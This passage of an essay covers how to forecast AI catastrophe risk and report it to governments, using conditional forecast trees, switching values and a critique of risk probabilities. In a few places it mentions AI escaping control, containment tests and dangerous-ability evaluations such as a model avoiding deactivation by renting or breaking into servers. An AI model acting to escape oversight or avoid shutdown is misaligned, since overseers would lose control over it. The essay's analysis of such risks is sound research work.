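These medians come from different people, so the figures are only rough, but they still show that the ranking changes. News of a solution to alignment has a lower information score than a change of mind among researchers, but it is worth more here because it would bring the risk much further below 7 percent. The METR question is the best at narrowing the disagreement, but it is worth nothing to this group, which would adopt the safeguard after either answer. The median skeptic would reject the safeguard after either answer, having put the risk at 1 percent if METR found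 these abilities.

Some decisions don't depend on which group is right. At their final medians of 0.12 percent and 20 percent, both groups should adopt a safeguard that costs 0.05 percent of the harm and reject one that costs 30 percent. One participant saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that most of humanity dies.

### Conditional trees

The 5 percent ceiling might mean only that the participants hadn't thought of the right questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to find them. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would shift their estimates of AI-related extinction by 2100, then which further events would matter if those happened, and so on, forming a tree. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then made forecasts, and the researchers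 compared 13 of the questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

Nine of the 13 questions scored higher than all the popular questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The highest-scoring question, at 6.3 percent of the maximum, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. The highest-scoring question with a 2030 deadline, at 3.6 percent, was whether AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing their assets or keeping them from voting. The highest-scoring popular question reached 0.3 percent.

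The method clearly improves on choosing questions by popularity, although eight forecasters are too few to support a precise ratio. It didn't remove the ceiling. Superforecasters again learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also wanted to know whether anyone had aligned an advanced system. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to public forecasting.

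### Can short-run evidence settle a long-run disagreement?

Much of the disagreement in the 2023 project concerned what happens after 2030. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40 and 30 percent, to a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction and the loss of half the population. The concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100.

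Rosenberg and colleagues also trace the gap to how the two groups reason. Skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and expected the world to change slowly. The concerned group doubted that past rates of change are any guide to something unprecedented. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to argue from theory, so a preference for theoretical arguments may come from the position being defended. Another commenter agreed that this was probably the explanation, but thought that a complicated argument that fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record is probably too weak to rely on.

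One reason not to conclude that short-run evidence is useless is that confident people will rate almost every question as uninformative, whatever evidence the next few years bring. Someone whose probability is p can't consistently expect more than a p/q chance of ever raising it to a higher value q. A skeptic at 0.1 percent can therefore expect at most a 10 percent chance of reaching 1 percent, and at most a 0.5 percent chance of reaching 20 percent.

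Waiting for METR's answer was worth nothing to either group in the earlier example, but it can be worthwhile for an observer who doesn't know which group to trust. Suppose she gives each group's median forecasts an even chance of being right. The concerned group gave a 25 percent chance that METR would find the dangerous abilities and the skeptics gave 1 percent, so a positive finding would raise her trust in the concerned group from 50 to 96 percent. Her estimate of the risk would then rise from about 12 to 24 percent, whereas it would fall to 10 percent if METR found nothing by the deadline. For a safeguard costing 15 percent of the harm, waiting for the answer would be worth 1.2 percent of the harm to her. This assumes that a group that is right about 2030 is also right about 2100, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far that holds.

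The conditional forecasts are unreliable. The concerned group spent ten minutes estimating the risk if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030 and put it at 37 percent, then lowered that to 17 percent after spending an hour on the question. Its members also expected new AI policies to change their estimates little, but several later lowered them because policymakers had begun to pay attention. Nobody asked how several surprises at once would change people's estimates, though a combination could change them more than any single surprise.

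### Questions that events have begun to answer

One of the 2023 questions asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or an open Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The community that maintains Lean, a proof-checking language, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A panel of experts makes the formal ruling on the question, but the proof appears to meet its terms because the hypothesis is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list.

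The concerned group had given the breakthrough a 10 percent chance and the skeptics 20 percent. Neither group expected it to change the risk much. The concerned group's median risk was 20 percent if it happened and about 24 percent if it didn't, while the skeptics' was 0.12 percent if it happened and 0.10 percent if it didn't. The observer above, applying her rule mechanically, would now trust the skeptics twice as much as the concerned group because they had thought the breakthrough more likely. It would be strange to favor the skeptics because AI advanced faster than both groups expected, which is why a single question is a poor test of a worldview.

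Other results point the opposite way. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, records that a Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. The 2023 participants also forecast the chance that AI would beat a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. The median was 33 percent in the concerned group and 19 percent among the skeptics. That contest hasn't happened yet, but *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July the institute found AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark.

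These results bear on how fast AI improves, which was never the main source of disagreement about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun surveying a larger group of specialists repeatedly, in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites the panel's ninth survey, in which experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. The difference from the 2023 figures doesn't show that opinion has moved, because the people, the dates and the definition of catastrophe all differ. Asking the same panel the same questions again could show whether opinion is changing, and comparing any change with the updates people had predicted would test the conditional forecasts.

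The Forecasting Research Institute also has AI models forecast catastrophic risks every week and estimate how those risks would change if AI capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). This amounts to a one-way analysis of capability growth. These estimates call for caution because, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

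### What to study first

The essay also distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal ones. If forecasters expect more danger in worlds where the United States regulates AI strictly, they may mean only that frightening events would have prompted the rules. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most of their participants answered this way. A government choosing a policy needs to know what the policy would do, so a question can score well as a warning sign but be useless for that choice.

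Tests for dangerous abilities are a strong candidate for funding because nearly all the skeptics and many of the concerned group would take a positive result seriously. The tests need to be worded more clearly first. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether "avoiding being deactivated" meant renting servers from several cloud companies or breaking into secure computing clusters, which is much harder. Some concerned participants would even find a positive result reassuring, as a sign that testing works. Unless people agree in advance on what a result would mean, they can all accept it without changing their views. The same problem affects the longer-term question of whether global output will grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070. Ten participants thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower the risk, and four saw no effect.

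The productivity of safety research also deserves study, because plausible values lie on both sides of the switching values in Gan's model of a slowdown and Jones's model of spending. Researchers can measure part of it now through experiments, although success on today's systems may not carry over to more capable ones. Containment, which best separated low-risk from high-risk forecasts in Froolow's survey, is harder to judge. Researchers can test whether current models escape from controlled environments, but they may not learn whether people could contain a far more capable system until one exists, which is too late to inform the decision to build it.

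## How should the results be reported?

A government that must decide before research can settle these unknowns needs to know how much the advice it receives depends on them. An analyst can show this in a page or two by giving the conclusion and the decision rule first, then the model.

### The format, filled in

In the example model, the government should adopt the safeguard because the probability of catastrophe, P, averages 17 percent over the 27 combinations of inputs, which exceeds the safeguard's cost of 7 percent of the harm. At the central values, P is 13.1 percent. The analyst should report both figures because they can lead to different advice. If the safeguard cost 15 percent of the harm, the government would reject it based on the central figure but adopt it based on the average. The average is the right figure for comparing expected losses.

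The next part has one row per assumption.

| Assumption | Low, central, high | End that raises risk | Source | P at low and high values | Switching value | Changes the conclusion alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M: dangerous AI escapes control if nobody slows down | 0.05, 0.2, 0.6 | High | Invented | 3.3%, 39.4% | 0.107 | Yes |
| D: someone builds dangerous AI | 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 | High | Invented | 8.2%, 15.6% | 0.43 | No |
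| C: developers coordinate on a slowdown | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | Low | Invented | 15.0%, 10.2% | 0.94 | No |

In a real analysis, the source column should give the evidence, the percentiles that "low" and "high" stand for, and who chose them and when. An entry such as "10th and 90th percentiles from a survey of 40 researchers, fixed before the first run" gives readers something to check, unlike "expert judgment".

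The analyst should report the joint cases after the table. P falls below 7 percent in 10 of the 27 combinations, which are the nine with M at its low value and the one with M central, D low and C high. Since the decision depends on the average, the analyst should also report how much probability someone would have to assign to the low value of M to reject the safeguard. This is about 81 percent if they split the remaining probability equally between the central and high values.

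The last part lists what the analyst held fixed, with a switching value wherever one exists. The analyst calculates these switching values with D, M and C set to their central values.

| Held fixed | Value used | Value that would change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that a slowdown removes | 60% | None; even at 100%, P is 11.2% |
| Cost of the safeguard, as a share of the harm | 7% | 13.1% |
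| Share of the risk that the safeguard removes | 100% | 53% |
| Number of developers who could independently lose control | One | None; more developers raise P |
| Dependence between D, M and C | None | Not found; the average stayed above 7% in both cases tried |

The third row shows a serious weakness in the example. A safeguard that removed only half the risk would not be worth its cost at the central values, and few real safeguards could be counted on to remove more. The government could not have seen this problem from the table of inputs, because the safeguard's effectiveness isn't one of the three parameters.

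A minister may read only two sentences, so those sentences have to include the condition that would reverse the advice:

> The government should adopt the safeguard if it removes at least about half of the risk of catastrophe. The average risk is 17 percent, and the safeguard is worth its cost when the risk is above 7 percent. The advice would change if dangerous AI had less than an 11 percent chance of escaping control, instead of the assumed 20 percent. No plausible change in either the speed of AI progress or the chance of a slowdown would reverse the advice on its own.

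### What governments already require

The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guidance on appraising public spending and regulation, already requires civil servants to produce much of this. They have to conduct sensitivity analysis and calculate switching values for at least the preferred option, and include both when they present the results. They should also give a central estimate and a range for uncertain costs and benefits, and explain the assumptions behind them.

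The guidance differs from the format above in a few ways. It defines the central estimate as the most likely value, which is 13.1 percent in the example, but also allows the expected value, which is 17 percent. It suggests Monte Carlo analysis for proposals with high costs and high risks, so an appraisal of a smaller proposal could meet the minimum by varying one input at a time and miss the combination that lowers P to 6.4 percent. The UK government also warns that confidence intervals often fail to capture rare, extreme outcomes, which are the main concern in AI risk.

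When analysts can't value a benefit in money, such as preventing a catastrophe, they can use a technique from the *Green Book*. They calculate how much the benefit would have to be worth for the proposal to break even, then say whether it is likely to be worth that much. Suppose the safeguard cost $50 billion, rather than a share of the harm. At an average risk of 17 percent, it would be worth adopting if a catastrophe did more than about $294 billion of damage. That is less than a third of the $1 trillion that Carlsmith used to define a high-impact failure, so analysts could make the decision without putting a value on human extinction.

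US federal agencies analyse major regulations under a 1993 executive order, following instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) replaced instructions from 2003, but according to the White House list of memoranda, the new circular was withdrawn and the old one reinstated on February 12, 2025. Under the 2003 version, agencies should test plausible alternatives to their main assumptions, and can look for "switch points" where net benefits change sign. For rules with economic effects of $1 billion or more a year, they should also present a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty. A costly federal rule on AI would probably need one. Neither country's guidance applies to an AI company that publishes its own risk estimate.

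### Who chose the assumptions, and why?

An analyst can meet these requirements and still start from assumptions that suit whoever paid for the work. Saltelli and colleagues developed sensitivity auditing to deal with this. An audit covers the whole process that produced a model, including who chose the question, what they left out and who gains from the answer. The European Commission recommends the method, which has seven rules. An auditor could apply them to the example like this.

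| Rule | Question about the example model |
|---|---|
| Check for rhetorical use of mathematics | Does the decimal in 13.1 percent reflect any evidence? |
| Hunt for assumptions | Why should a slowdown remove 60 percent of the risk? |
| Detect "garbage in, garbage out" | Did anyone narrow a range to make the result look more certain? |
| Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do | Did the analyst say openly that M decides the result? |
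| Aim for transparency | Can an outsider rerun the calculation? |
| Do the right sums | Is one safeguard, adopted or rejected, the real choice? |
| Analyse uncertainty and sensitivity properly | Did the analyst vary the inputs together? |

The sixth rule covers problems that varying D, M and C can't reveal. If the government could instead fund inspections at half the cost, a finding that the safeguard is better than nothing would be true but unhelpful. The 7 percent also needs an audit. A developer that has to pay for the safeguard has a reason to estimate its cost high, and a company that sells safety testing has a reason to estimate it low. Such an interest doesn't make a number wrong, but readers should know about it, and the analyst should rerun the decision with the other side's figure.

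### How a claim of robustness can mislead

Readers can't judge a claim that "the conclusion is robust" unless they know which inputs the analyst varied and how far. In the example, an analyst who gave M a range of 0.15 to 0.25 could truthfully report that no input changes the conclusion alone, since P would fall only to 9.8 percent at M's low value. The switching value would still be 0.107, which is below that range. Analysts can test whether their ranges are too narrow by asking people who disagree with them whether the switching value is plausible. They can also check their ranges against past errors. The UK government tells its analysts to adjust new forecasts for such errors, and AI forecasters can do the same for capability milestones, although not for catastrophes.

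A different analyst might use honest ranges but vary only D and C. Neither would reverse the advice anywhere in its range, so the analyst could accurately call the conclusion "robust to AI progress and international coordination". But the analysis would leave out the only input that can reverse the advice on its own. An analyst can catch such omissions by going through the formula term by term, including the constants and the threshold, and requiring either a switching value or a reason for leaving the term out. This check is how we found the importance of the safeguard's effectiveness above.

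Some conclusions are robust because they are so vague. Most people would probably accept that "AI poses a serious risk that deserves attention" at every value of P in the grid, from 1.6 to 53.6 percent. Before running the model, the analyst should write down a result that would lead them to withdraw the conclusion, because the analysis can't test a conclusion they would keep whatever the result.

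A column full of "No" entries can also hide an assumption that several rows share. For example, the ranges for D and C might both assume that governments stay relaxed about AI. If a serious accident alarmed them, they might ban some projects and agree to slow others, which would lower D and raise C together. As the joint cases show, that could reverse the advice even though changing either value alone would not. Analysts can find such cases by listing the data, experts and expectations behind each row, then changing each shared item in every row that depends on it at once. The same test applies to agreement between models, such as the AI Futures Project's three forecasting methods, which shared one model of research progress.

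The last problem is that an analyst can choose a range to make the conclusion look robust, which is hard to see in a finished table. An analyst who knows that the conclusion changes at an M of 0.107 could set the low value at 0.11, report a P of 7.2 percent there, and call the conclusion robust. A range that stops just short of the switching value is a warning sign, though it can happen by chance. A better test is to have someone who hasn't seen the results set the ranges independently, and then compare the two sets. Analysts can protect themselves by publishing dated ranges before the first run and recording every later change.

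### Do the numbers give false precision?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), disputes the assumption that estimates of AI risk are good enough to put in a table. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but no such theory covers technological progress and governance. The third is personal judgment, which produces very different answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent, while three quarters of superforecasters put it at 1 percent or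 less.

A forecaster's good track record is little evidence that their estimates of rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet telling the two apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and about a trillion with another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that AI risk estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that forecast it.

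Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about political legitimacy as well as accuracy. A state that restricts people, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that doesn't rest on controversial beliefs they could reasonably reject. A guess presented in a table could look like such a justification. Readers may also interpret the numbers differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her own 15 percent estimate as optimistic, but Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

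The main reply is that decisions depend on numbers whether or not anyone writes them down. If a government compares expected losses and rejects the safeguard in the example, it is acting as though the average risk were below 7 percent. A table makes that assumption visible and lets critics dispute M or D instead of arguing about whether the danger is "serious" or "negligible", words that are themselves rough estimates. One reader commented on the essay that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate, it is also hard to be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI would be unnecessary and would probably increase the risk.

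American air pollution policy offers a parallel. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its air rules while it looked for other methods, saying that its practice had conveyed too much certainty. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that critics responded that the agency now valued human life at zero dollars. In a cost-benefit comparison, a missing benefit does count as zero. But according to the same article, the Clean Air Act requires the agency to set these standards without weighing industry's costs against monetized health benefits, so the missing figure need not determine the rule. The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is limited in the same way, because a government that rejects the safeguard for lack of authority to impose it has made no implicit estimate of P.

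Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Checking whether a policy meets the first condition is a sensitivity analysis. The second is much more demanding, because it rules out any safeguard whose only benefit is to reduce AI risk, however cheap it is. The commenter suggested adding the opposite condition, that policies should help if the risk is high. Some measures, such as better computer security, might meet both, but the two conditions don't settle whether to adopt a costly safeguard that helps only if the risk is high.

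The objection is strongest against a government that justifies a costly restriction by citing a single extinction probability or the average of a survey. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to academic forecasting, to companies using forecasts in their own decisions, or to forecasts of AI milestones, which people can check. They also ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, which could go in the source column. Their objection has less force against a switching value, since the 0.107 in the example is calculated from the formula, the cost of the safeguard and the other inputs, without a forecast of M. Someone still has to judge whether M is higher than 0.107. The reply supports using a table to compare options and find the source of a disagreement, but it doesn't show that any entry is accurate or that people who reject the entries should accept a restriction based on them.

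An analyst can reduce false precision by reporting how much evidence supports each number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of the sides, one with a star and two blank. The share of sides certain to have a star, called belief, is one in six, and the share that could have one, called plausibility, is four in six. A person asked for the probability of a star might reasonably say one in three, the share among the visible sides, but that answer doesn't show that three sides are still unseen.

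Policymakers can get the missing information by also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn shows that a 25 percent estimate could come from someone who is 25 percent certain of catastrophe and 75 percent certain of safety, or from someone who is 0.1 percent certain of catastrophe, 0.3 percent certain of safety and otherwise ignorant. For the first expert, belief and plausibility are both 25 percent, so the 7 percent safeguard is worth adopting. For the second, belief is 0.1 percent and plausibility is 99.7 percent, so the advice depends on how the government chooses to act when it doesn't know. The report must include that choice in the decision rule at the top of the page.
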